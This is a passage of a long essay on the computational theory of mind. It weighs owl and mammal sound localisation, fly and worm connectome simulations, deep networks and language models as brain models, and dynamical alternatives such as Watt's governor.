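Forty years later Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found the arrangement in the barn owl, which can catch mice by sound alone. Fibres from the two ears enter a nucleus in the owl's brainstem from opposite sides. As they moved an electrode through the nucleus, pulses from one ear arrived later and later and pulses from the other earlier and earlier. The neurons between the fibres responded most when pulses from both ears arrived together.

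Mammals also have brainstem neurons that compare the timing of pulses from the two ears, but the map has been much harder to find. In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many neurons in guinea pigs respond best to delays longer than the animal's head can produce. On Jeffress's account such neurons would be useless, because they would represent places no sound could come from. But their responses change steeply across the delays that do occur, so the brain could tell a sound's direction by comparing the total activity on its two sides. A year later, experiments on gerbils suggested that precisely timed inhibition, rather than the length of the fibres, sets some of these delays. Researchers still disagree about how far mammals depart from Jeffress's model.

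The model is therefore nearly right about owls and partly right about mammals. Its claim that neurons detect coincidences holds for both, but its claims about fibre length and the map fit mammals poorly. Researchers can measure each claim separately, so they can learn from the model without deciding whether all of it is true. The mammalian experiments changed the account of how the brain carries out the timing computation, but not the general idea that it performs one.

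### From a wiring diagram to a working fly

Researchers can also make predictions by copying a brain's wiring into a computer model and running it. They have a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, for the fruit fly's brain.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome shows which cells connect, but not how each cell responds to its inputs. They estimated the unknown values by training the network to detect motion in video, without using any recordings from flies. They then compared the model's neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies and found broad agreement. Those results were already known, so the model didn't predict them in advance, but they were a fair test because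 the modellers hadn't used them to train the network.

The researchers assumed that the circuit's job is to detect motion, and used that assumption in a computer model to work out the properties they couldn't get from the wiring alone. If the assumption had been badly wrong, the simulated cells would probably have behaved unlike real ones.

Philip Shiu and colleagues, also in 2024, simulated the fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, using simple threshold units with a leak as neurons. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity in the simulation spread to cells that help a fly start to feed. They then activated cells in real flies to test further predictions about which ones would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and many were correct. These predictions were new, but they give less support to the claim that brains run algorithms,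 because the team mostly let signals spread through a copy of the wiring, as one could let water spread through a copy of a city's pipes.

More such predictions have yet to be tested. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) argued from the connections alone that six types of cell in the fly's visual system respond to the orientation of edges, and was published so that others could check this with recordings. In 2025 researchers released maps showing how the fly's brain connects to its nerve cord, which let modellers follow signals from the senses to the neurons that control the legs and wings.

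The limits of such simulations are fairly well understood. *Connectomes*, a recent review, calls a simulation of this kind "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain. The map doesn't show directly whether a connection excites or inhibits, so modellers infer this from the chemical it probably uses, and they guess the connection's strength from the number of synapses. They also leave out the slower chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. If each of ten connections in a circuit might either excite or inhibit, the circuit could work in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives an example of the resulting uncertainty. Some analyses of the fly's wiring suggest that signals can spread quickly across the whole brain, but the paper's own analysis suggests that small groups of neurons work almost independently. It concludes that researchers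 will have to stimulate neurons to find out.

### The worm that nobody could run

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how little a wiring diagram may explain. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their connections in 1986. More than thirty years later, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concluded that the connections could not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, set out to simulate the entire animal, but Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) wrote in *c302* that nobody had yet determined how much detail each simulated neuron needs. They therefore built software that lets researchers try several levels.

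Modellers have since made progress by including the body. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) connected a model of 279 neurons to simulated muscles and produced typical crawling movements by injecting current into particular cells. *From small brains to smart machines*, a recent review, describes a more detailed model in which the worm's neurons, soft body and surroundings affect one another. In such models the simulated worms can crawl convincingly, but reproducing a known movement is easier than predicting what a worm will do in a new situation, and no simulation yet reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour.

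A fly with over 100,000 neurons has been easier to simulate than a worm with 302. One reason is that the fly modellers predicted only which cells take part in feeding or detecting motion, not the fly's overall behaviour. Another is that worm neurons mostly signal with smooth changes in voltage rather than pulses, and often influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells without a synapse. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time, recorded the others, and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested. If many signals don't use the mapped connections, a simulation of those connections will be inaccurate however powerful the computer is.

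The worm counts against the hope that researchers can work out a nervous system's algorithm from a map of its connections. It also gives reason to doubt that a successful simulation of one fly reflex is a sign that the rest of the fly's behaviour can be simulated too. But it isn't evidence that nervous systems don't compute.

### Donkey Kong and the limits of the methods

Even perfect data might not be enough. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 transistors exactly. As the chip's "behaviours" they used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders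 and Pitfall, because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play them.

Someone who explained the chip well would say that it follows stored instructions, and would describe how transistors form logic gates and how logic gates form an adder.

They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred more were needed for only one or two of the games. The transistors that stopped only one game do simple things such as helping to add two numbers, and that game happened to need them during start-up when the others did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

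Next, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve pulse and looked for transistors that responded to something on the screen. Some switched more often after pixels of a certain brightness, just as neurons in visual areas respond to particular features. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly connected with brightness. The switching was probably correlated with brightness because both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

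Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which got some connections right, but missed an obvious one while the chip ran Pitfall. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns produced some that matched the chip's clock and the signal that sets whether it reads or writes memory. Those signals are real and important, but someone who knew only this would not know that the chip follows instructions.

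Jonas and Kording admit that a brain isn't a processor and that their experiments were crude. They say that removing transistors would have told them more if they had made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists often design tasks to isolate one function, though it's hard to be sure that a task has done so. But the chip should have been the easier case, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no hidden data.

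The chip is a stored-program computer, yet the usual methods failed to show how it computes. When the same methods fail to find an algorithm in a brain, that is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one. The methods also produced impressive-looking but misleading findings about the chip. A neuron whose activity matches a quantity in a model may be as misleading as the transistor whose activity seemed to depend on brightness.

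This worry applies to Schultz's original recordings, because many signals could rise and fall with surprise in one simple task. Steinberg's experiment, the seven patterns of stimulation and the second bump in the fly's compass are harder to dismiss, because researchers started with a definite idea of what the circuit was for, predicted what would happen if they interfered with it, and then tested the prediction. Jonas and Kording think that anyone who guessed a system's structure correctly could test the guess fairly easily, but they doubt that the guess will come from data. For dopamine, the fly's compass and the owl's ears, it came from people who had first asked how a signal could be calculated.

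## How a successful model can drift: deep networks and the visual cortex

Deep networks get their procedures from training. Engineers choose a layout and a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and training adjusts millions of connection strengths until the network does the task well. Each unit still adds up its inputs, much like McCulloch and Pitts's neuron, but no theorist works out the steps in advance. If training led a network to the same steps that brains use, neuroscientists could get algorithms for the brain as a by-product of engineering, and for some years this seemed to be happening.

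### How to score a network against a brain

Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. The first area, V1, responds to simple features such as edges. Inferotemporal cortex, or IT, comes late in the chain, and many of its neurons respond to complex things such as faces.

To compare a network with IT, researchers show both the same images. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe the usual test, which belongs to a public collection called Brain-Score. It uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes in the IT of monkeys. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many units:

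predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b.

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the activities of the network's units. A computer chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the neuron's responses to 90 percent of the images. The researchers then keep the weights fixed and check how well the sum predicts responses to the other 10 percent.

A neuron never responds to a picture in exactly the same way twice, and no model could predict the random part. Suppose each response is a signal that depends on the picture, plus noise that doesn't. If the experimenters show every picture twice, the correlation between the two sets of responses estimates

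reliability = variance of the signal / (variance of the signal + variance of the noise).

If the responses have a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect model could explain only 80 percent of their variance. A network whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the responses explains 0.5², or 25 percent. Its neural predictivity is the share of the explainable variance that it explains, which is 0.25/0.8, or about 31 percent. Some researchers instead divide the correlation by its highest possible value, √0.8, and report 0.56 for the same result, so readers can't always compare scores from different papers.

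The correction is fair, but it can make a weak result look strong. If the reliability were 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 would explain 9 percent of the variance but 90 percent of the explainable variance.

### When better networks were better models

In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet did far better than earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a year later Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as IT neurons do. A network trained only to recognise objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. Like the success of the dopamine formula, this was impressive because engineers had developed such networks for another purpose. It also supported an older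 theory that this part of the brain evolved to recognise objects quickly from any angle.

Networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict IT better. The usual measure of accuracy is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) cited an earlier analysis in which accuracy on ImageNet and prediction of IT had a correlation of 0.92, though the link was weaker among the best networks. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, called deep networks the best available model of how primates recognise things at a glance, but warned that a network can match an animal's performance without doing the task the same way.

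### The turn at 70 percent

Linsley and colleagues have since reported that the relationship reversed. In their 2025 analysis of the Brain-Score data, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, at which point they explained about half of the variance. Beyond that point, predictivity fell as accuracy rose. This trend describes the best predictors at each level of accuracy, and individual networks vary a good deal around it.

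They then tested hundreds of networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. Their measure of human accuracy came from a year-long experiment in which five people labelled ImageNet photographs. They found that 111 networks were about as accurate as people and 4 were more accurate. One of these four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

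They also looked for features that good predictors had in common. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with better prediction. Among the more accurate ones, the number of layers, the type of layout and the variety of the training data did not explain the differences in prediction, and neither did anything else they examined.

The 2023 study gives a better idea of what went wrong. Linsley and colleagues compared 135 networks with recordings from monkeys looking at different points of the same picture, so that the experimenters could map which parts of it drove each neuron. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually go with faces, but in highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. Training networks without labels or on deliberately misleading images,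 both supposedly more natural methods, made no difference. The sample was small, with 14 pictures for each of two monkeys and 95 neurons in all, from areas chosen because they respond to faces. But the study also found a decline in three other sets of recordings.

### What people click on

If accurate networks rely on the background, they should differ from people as well as from monkeys. Linsley and Serre's group had collected data that could test this with an online game, ClickMe, in which players teach a "virtual student" to recognise objects by marking the parts of a picture that matter most. The players largely agreed with one another. Researchers can make a similar map of what matters for a network's decision by calculating how much the decision would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

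The closest network captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks captured much less. They relied on features such as background textures and watermarks. If many photographs of one kind of object came from the same supplier, the supplier's watermark would help a network identify the object in that collection but not elsewhere.

The team then trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

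recognition error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map),

where λ sets how much the maps count. They trained six networks in this way, with human maps for 200,000 images. The six still recognised objects well, and they predicted all three groups of neurons in the 2023 study better than any ordinary network did. The extra training used clicks from people, not recordings from monkeys, so the better match wasn't simply a result of fitting the networks to those neurons. The networks also kept their basic layouts, which suggests that the layouts weren't the main problem.

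### Falling, or only flat

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) also found a decline, using a different measure, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They asked whether networks and monkeys find the same pictures hard to classify. For pictures of cars and planes, for example, a statistical method finds the combination of a monkey's neurons that best separates the two, and scores each picture by how car-like it is. The same method scores each picture for a network. The two sets of scores will be strongly correlated if they put the same cars close to the planes.

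After a correction for noise, the correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. Between the monkeys and 43 networks it averaged only 0.29, and it was lower for networks that were more accurate on ImageNet. Larger training sets didn't help. Brain-Score uses the same recordings for IT, though, so this confirms the decline with a new measure on data from the same monkeys.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a levelling-off instead. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary size and training data separately. The average match to neurons in four visual areas followed

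score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16),

where C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. As C grows, the second term shrinks and the score approaches 0.48. To halve the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.16), or about 76 times as much computing. They also measured whether networks confuse the same objects as primates do, and that score followed 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06). In principle it approaches a perfect 1, but halving the gap would take roughly 100,000 times as much computing.

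The newest study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), extends the result to people. It used eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from scanners and scalp sensors in people. Scores on all eight rose with more training and then levelled off. Newer networks such as DINOv3, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions, reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

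The two groups may disagree about whether predictivity falls partly because their methods differ. Linsley's group drew trend lines that could turn downwards, but the formulas in both of Gokce's papers only allow curves that rise towards a ceiling, so they can't show a gentle fall. However, Gokce and colleagues also checked their curves against networks they had not used to fit them. These networks followed the same trends, which counts against a steep general decline. Linsley's group also ranks networks by accuracy on ImageNet, which engineers can raise by means that have little to do with vision in general, whereas Gokce's group ranks them by the resources used to train them.

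Results for DINOv3 are mixed. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), a version with 7 billion connection strengths explained 12 percent of the variance in human visual cortex, while two much smaller networks of an older type explained 18 and 19 percent. But *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that DINOv3's early layers best predict early visual areas and its late layers higher regions. The order of the layers also matched the order in which the brain's responses occur. So at least one recent network still processes images in stages somewhat like the brain's, even if it predicts the brain's responses no better than older networks do.

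In the 2010s, better engineering seemed to steadily improve models of the visual cortex, but nobody in this dispute has found that it still does.

### Whether the score measures the right thing

The problem may be the score rather than the networks. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. For each of the 1,891 pairs of pictures, they measured how much the two patterns of activity differed in the brain and in the network. They did this for trained networks and for untrained ones with random connection strengths, both before and after adjusting how much each feature counted to fit the brain data.

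| Networks | Share of explainable variance, on average |
|---|---|
| Untrained, not fitted | 12% |
| Untrained, fitted | 21% |
| Trained, not fitted | about 20% |
| Trained, fitted | 48% |

An untrained network can't recognise anything, yet after fitting it did about as well as a trained network without fitting. After both training and fitting, all nine networks did about equally well, though they ranged from 8 to 201 layers and from 1.24 million to 138 million connection strengths. We therefore can't use this test to tell which of them works most like a brain. Storrs and colleagues concluded, more positively, that the features the networks share, such as many layers of filters that each respond to a small part of the image, matter more than their differences.

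Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that even excellent predictions don't show that a model and the brain share a mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work differently. They describe an experiment in which researchers added small patches of pixels to pictures, so that the position of a patch revealed the picture's category, and a network learned to classify the pictures by the patches. With some placements of the patches, the network resembled monkey IT as closely as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, although the monkeys had seen no patches. The linear map adds to the problem, because a weighted sum of thousands of features, like a large supply of epicycles, can fit a wide range of data even when the model is wrong.

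Bowers and colleagues also complain that networks explain almost none of what psychologists have found about vision. If a cat in a picture is given the texture of elephant skin, people still call it a cat, but many networks call it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature of an image at a time and check whether networks and people react the same way.

The journal printed their article with replies. James DiCarlo and six colleagues, some of whom run Brain-Score, answered that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model. They argued that a theory of vision ultimately has to work on images, and that a separate explanation for each laboratory effect would cover almost none of the images people see. They promised to add psychologists' experiments to Brain-Score and reported that some networks had already passed one of them. Tal Golan and 14 colleagues argued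 that networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. They think the field is progressive in Lakatos's sense because each failure leads to better models. For example, after researchers discovered that networks rely on texture, others developed training methods that make them rely more on shape.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied that they had never recommended giving up networks. They pointed out that the discovery about texture came from controlled experiments, not from prediction scores. They also argued that a model doesn't have to work on photographs, because several simpler models of vision explain findings that deep networks don't.

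Golan and colleagues are right that the failure of some networks doesn't refute all networks. But a large enough network can imitate almost any process, so the success of some networks doesn't confirm the general idea either. Likewise for the computer model, if falling scores don't count against the claim that the visual cortex runs an algorithm, the rising scores of the 2010s were not strong evidence for it.

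The fall does count against a narrower hypothesis, that networks become more like IT whenever they get better at labelling photographs. Most likely, the goals of engineers and biologists have diverged. A change in training improved the match, and the comparison with human clicks doesn't depend on the disputed score. Linsley and Serre proposed a remedy in the title of their 2023 comment on the article by Bowers and colleagues, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*. A weak score could still explain the levelling-off that Gokce and colleagues found, since good models will all get similar marks on a test that can't distinguish between them.

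### Language models and the listening brain

Large language models are the newest machines that people compare with the brain. Many of them learn to predict the next word of a text. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets a different list in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. To compare a model with a brain, researchers usually have people listen to a story in a scanner and then fit a linear map from the model's numbers to the people's brain activity.

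*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which language models predicted brain activity better than older methods did. In several of them, deeper layers of the model best predicted activity in regions that handle more complex aspects of language. If this pattern holds up, models and brains may process language in similar stages.

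Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. On more than 200 language tasks, including grammar, meaning and reasoning, these models did substantially worse than similar models that still matched the brain. The match therefore seems to depend on information that the models need. But any system that understands language presumably needs to keep track of grammar and meaning, so brains and models could share this information and still calculate it in different ways.

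Yang and colleagues tested the idea of a shared mechanism more directly, with scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity in all three groups, in largely the same regions. But the models' deeper layers didn't systematically match higher brain regions, and the models didn't consistently beat a much simpler method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. If the predictions came from the way a model combines words, the models should have had a clear advantage. Yang and colleagues think the models' accuracy mostly reflects stable information about words and their meanings.

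Their test could have missed some effects of context. They mainly used versions of BERT, a small model by today's standards, and the scanner took one picture every two seconds, long enough for a reader to say several words. But *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), a study of conversation, supports the same conclusion. It removed different kinds of information from the models and measured how much worse their predictions became. Removing information about individual words made the most difference, especially when people were speaking. The study also supports the view that models predict brain activity well partly because they contain such varied features.

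Noise correction has also caused trouble with language models. Bowers and colleagues discuss a 2021 paper which reported that these models predict nearly 100 percent of the explainable variance in responses to written sentences. In three of its four datasets, the explainable variance was only 4 to 10 percent of the total variance. The models also predicted responses in brain areas that don't specialise in language, in some analyses slightly better than in those that do. Bowers and colleagues compare this with a deliberately silly study that found correlations between the activity of neurons in a mouse and the price of cryptocurrency. Two things that change slowly often seem related, as the transistors and screen brightness did in Jonas and Kording's chip.

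Unlike Steinberg's dopamine study, none of these language studies interfered with the brain to test whether the model predicted the result. So far they give good evidence that brains and language models represent some of the same information, but weak evidence that the two run the same algorithm.

### How to notice drift

Drift is easy to miss because some other measure is always improving. Anyone who followed only ImageNet accuracy after 2018 would have seen steady progress. Plotting the models' match with the brain against the measure engineers are trying to raise, as Linsley and colleagues did, helps reveal drift. A flat line means the models have stopped getting closer to the brain, and a falling line means they are moving away from it.

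The source of an improvement also matters. Gokce and colleagues got their largest gains in score by using more recordings to fit the linear map, which doesn't change the network. They got smaller gains by training the networks on brain recordings as well as photographs. The smaller gains carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so they are better evidence that the networks had become more like brains.

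A network that matches the visual cortex well on one test should also match it well on others. Bowers and colleagues mention a network that scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1, ranking it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, ranking it outside the top 110. They also cite Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, who used a more powerful scanning method and found a much weaker match between networks and human visual areas than earlier studies had. With objects that people had never seen before, no layer of any network matched well. New objects are a harder test than more photographs of familiar ones, much as the phases of Venus were a harder test for Ptolemy's model than another year of planetary positions.

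The claim made about a model can drift as well as the model itself. Recordings could refute the claim that a given network recognises objects in the same way as IT, but not the claim that networks are a useful language for stating hypotheses. Researchers who start with the first claim and retreat to the second when scores drop are no longer testing anything. Those who only ever made the second claim still have to say which network is their hypothesis and what result would make them give it up.

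## What the computer model leaves out, and the rivals to it

When Bowers and colleagues criticised deep networks as models of vision, some opponents replied that these critics had no better model to offer. Supporters of the computer model have long defended it similarly, by asking what else the brain could be doing. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder answered them with the example of an eighteenth-century device for steam engines. According to *What else could it be?* (2010), a sympathetic blog post, he meant only to show that there was an alternative, not to rule out computation.

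A serious rival should explain something that the computer model doesn't, and preferably predict something that nobody knew. We also need to know whether accepting the rival would mean giving up the computer model or keeping it as an approximation.

### Two ways to keep an engine steady

Owners of cotton mills wanted steam engines to drive their machines at a constant speed. But the speed varied with boiler pressure and the engine's workload, so somebody or something had to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which lets steam into the engine.

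Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out van Gelder's version of a governor that does this by computation:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, calculate how far to turn the valve, and turn it.
4. Go back to step 1.

Such a governor would need a speedometer, a pressure gauge, devices to do the calculations, a device to move the valve, and something to keep the steps in order.

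James Watt's governor has none of these. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage starts to close the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, and ω the speed of the engine. Then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

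The left side is the arm's acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is gravity, which pulls the arm down (g is the strength of gravity and l the length of the arm). The third is friction, which opposes any movement and grows with r. If the engine runs steadily, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms balance, given by cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning 50 times a minute holds them about 44 degrees from the vertical, and one turning 60 times a minute holds them at about 60 degrees.

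A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes. This change depends on the valve, whose position depends on the arm angle θ, so each equation includes the variable that the other describes. Van Gelder calls this relation coupling. Each part continuously affects how the other is changing, and there is no point at which measurement ends and calculation begins.

Watt's arrangement still has some delay between measuring and correcting, because the arms have weight and take time to move. The blog post goes too far in saying that it avoids this delay. The arms' weight also makes friction necessary, since without friction the arms would keep swinging past the right angle and the engine would never settle.

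Van Gelder suggested that minds may be more like this governor than like a Turing machine.

### Whether the governor is an analog computer

A defender of the computer model can reply that Watt's governor does compute. The angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, and the linkage sets the valve according to that angle. By Maley's criterion this looks like analog computing, since the linkage responds to the angle, which is the property that represents the speed.

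Van Gelder expected this reply and denied that the angle represents anything. As Wheeler explains, the angle matches the speed only while the engine runs steadily, whereas the governor matters most when the speed is changing. The angle is also both a cause and an effect of the speed. These reasons are weak. A thermometer lags when the temperature changes, and the one in a thermostat affects the temperature it measures, but we still say that it represents the temperature. The philosopher William Bechtel argued that Watt added the arms precisely so that something in the machine would vary with the speed in a form the valve could use. The blogger who had praised van Gelder's argument admitted in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might be partly right.

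But this reply relies on a very broad meaning of "computer". Van Gelder never denied that the governor solves the problem, and Wheeler points out that carrying out a mathematical function is far too weak a notion of computation to explain thought. A toilet cistern has a float that rises with the water and closes a valve. If the governor is a computer, the cistern probably is too, and calling the brain a computer in this sense only means that some of its parts keep track of something and control something else. That isn't true of a bag of acid, but it is a much weaker claim than most people intend when they call the brain a computer.

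Anyone who accepts analog algorithms must also give up the idea that computing happens in a sequence. We can still assign jobs to the governor's parts, since the arms turn speed into an angle and the linkage turns the angle into a valve setting, but both work all the time. The computer model would then fail only for circuits whose parts affect one another so thoroughly that nobody can say what each contributes. Some dynamicists (supporters of van Gelder's approach) think much of the brain is like that.

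Theorists have described Watt's governor as if it contained a model of the steam engine and worked to reduce its own prediction errors. If this description fits a device that simple, the fact that it also fits a brain is weak evidence that the brain contains a model of anything.

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, argues that van Gelder drew too sharp a contrast between computational and dynamical models by using "computational" only for machines that manipulate symbols. Van Gelder therefore counted neural networks as noncomputational, although their builders say the networks compute. Eliasmith also doubts that the governor can do for dynamicists what the Turing machine does for their opponents. Mathematicians can prove that another kind of machine is equivalent to a Turing machine, but nobody has a test for whether a brain is relevantly similar to a governor.

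Van Gelder later accepted that dynamical systems can compute, and said he was arguing against the claim that people are digital computers. If so, he disagrees less with a defender of analog or noisy algorithms than his governor example suggests.

### Wagging fingers

Dynamicists have better evidence than the governor, some of it from finger movements. If you wag both index fingers slowly, you can keep them either mirroring each other or moving in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As you speed up, the parallel pattern becomes harder to maintain, until your fingers suddenly switch to the mirrored one. They tend to stay mirrored when you slow down again.

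In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single quantity φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles. It is 0 in the mirrored pattern and 180 degrees in the parallel one, and it changes according to

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here a and b are positive, and b gets smaller relative to a as the fingers speed up. Both patterns make the right side zero, so either can continue if nothing disturbs it. To see what a disturbance does, write φ as 180 degrees plus a small amount x. The equation becomes

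dx/dt = −(4b − a)x.

If 4b is greater than a, the disturbance dies away. If 4b is smaller than a, the disturbance grows and the fingers leave the parallel pattern. For the mirrored pattern, the same calculation gives −(4b + a)x, so the disturbance dies away and the pattern holds at any speed.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz knew about the switch before they wrote down the equation, so they get only modest credit for it. But the equation also implies that recovery from a nudge should get slower as the switch approaches. With a = 1, in arbitrary units of time, the figures are:

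| b | Rate of recovery, 4b − a | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | It grows instead |

Kelso and colleagues then nudged people's fingers and found that, as the theory predicted, the fingers recovered more slowly near the switch. They also found that the fingers wobbled more just before it, which the theory had predicted too. This is a new prediction in Lakatos's sense, and it came from thinking about stability rather than about which procedure the brain follows. A programmer could write a procedure that reproduces the slow recovery, but would have to put it in on purpose.

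But the equation doesn't include neurons. It describes how the fingers' movements are related, and someone still has to find the circuits that relate them.

Decisions are a harder test of the approach because they seem to involve weighing options. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed that a person's preferences drift up and down as attention moves between possible gains and losses, and that the person acts when one preference passes a threshold. They say this predicts people's choices better than theories with fixed preferences, and it also predicts how long people take to choose. Van Gelder used their related model of the decision to eat as his example of cognition without computation. However, Eliasmith points out that Busemeyer and Townsend themselves wrote of "computations" by an underlying neural system.

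### A small computer in a dynamical system

The roboticist Randall Beer, a leading dynamicist, has produced some of the best evidence on how the two approaches fit together. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer used simulated evolution to produce artificial animals with only a few neurons. Each animal met one of two smells and had to open its mouth only if the food was edible. Occasionally the smells swapped meanings without warning, so a successful animal had to change its behaviour after a mistake.

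Nobody designed the winning networks, so the researchers had to work out how they worked. They took a successful animal with three neurons and treated their activity as a point in three-dimensional space. After each smell or taste, the point lay in one of a few separate regions, and the next signal moved it to another region in a regular way. The researchers recognised this as a finite-state machine, one of the simplest idealised computers, and concluded that such circuits work by implementing such machines.

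The neurons' activity changed smoothly throughout, as the equations required. But the equations alone don't make it obvious that the animal remembers which smell currently means food. Here the computational description approximates the dynamical one, but it better explains what the animal has learned. Both descriptions also fit the fly's compass, since its bump of activity rests in a stable state, as the fingers do, and the circuit adds up turns.

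Mitchell drew much the same conclusion in 1998, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*. She thought that a full account of cognition would need both kinds of theory, and that the important problem was how structures that process information can emerge in a complex dynamical system. Beer has also grown wary of large claims for his own side. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he writes that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak by itself to be a scientific theory of anything. The same is true of the idea of an algorithm.

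### An active organ in a body

Cobb mainly objects that the computer metaphor encourages us to imagine a brain that waits for inputs and then processes them. He thinks we then forget that the brain is an active organ, in a body that acts on the world and has a long evolutionary history. This is a fair criticism of many laboratory experiments, in which an animal sits still and looks at pictures. It applies less to algorithms in general, since a program can run continuously and select its next input.

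The American psychologist James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology, went further. He argued that animals get what they need from the way light changes as they move, and don't have to build up a model of the world inside their heads. Suppose an object of width s is at distance D and approaches at speed v. It fills an angle of about s/D, which grows at a rate of sv/D². If we divide the angle by its rate of growth, we get

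(s/D) / (sv/D²) = D/v,

which is the time until the object arrives. An animal that responds to this ratio can act at the right moment without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. In 1981 David Lee and Paul Reddish applied the idea to gannets, seabirds that dive for fish and fold their wings just before they hit the water. The timing in their films fitted the ratio. Other researchers have since questioned how far animals rely on it alone.

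Ecological psychologists deserve credit for asking what information is available before asking what the brain calculates. But something in the bird still has to respond to the ratio. In the 1990s Hongjin Sun and Barrie Frost, using the ecological account to decide what to look for, found neurons in pigeons that begin to fire at a nearly constant time before an approaching object would hit the bird, whatever the object's size or speed. Sun and Frost called this computation. A follower of Gibson might say instead that the pigeon simply picks up the information, as the arms of Watt's governor respond to the engine.

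### Flatworms with their brains in backwards

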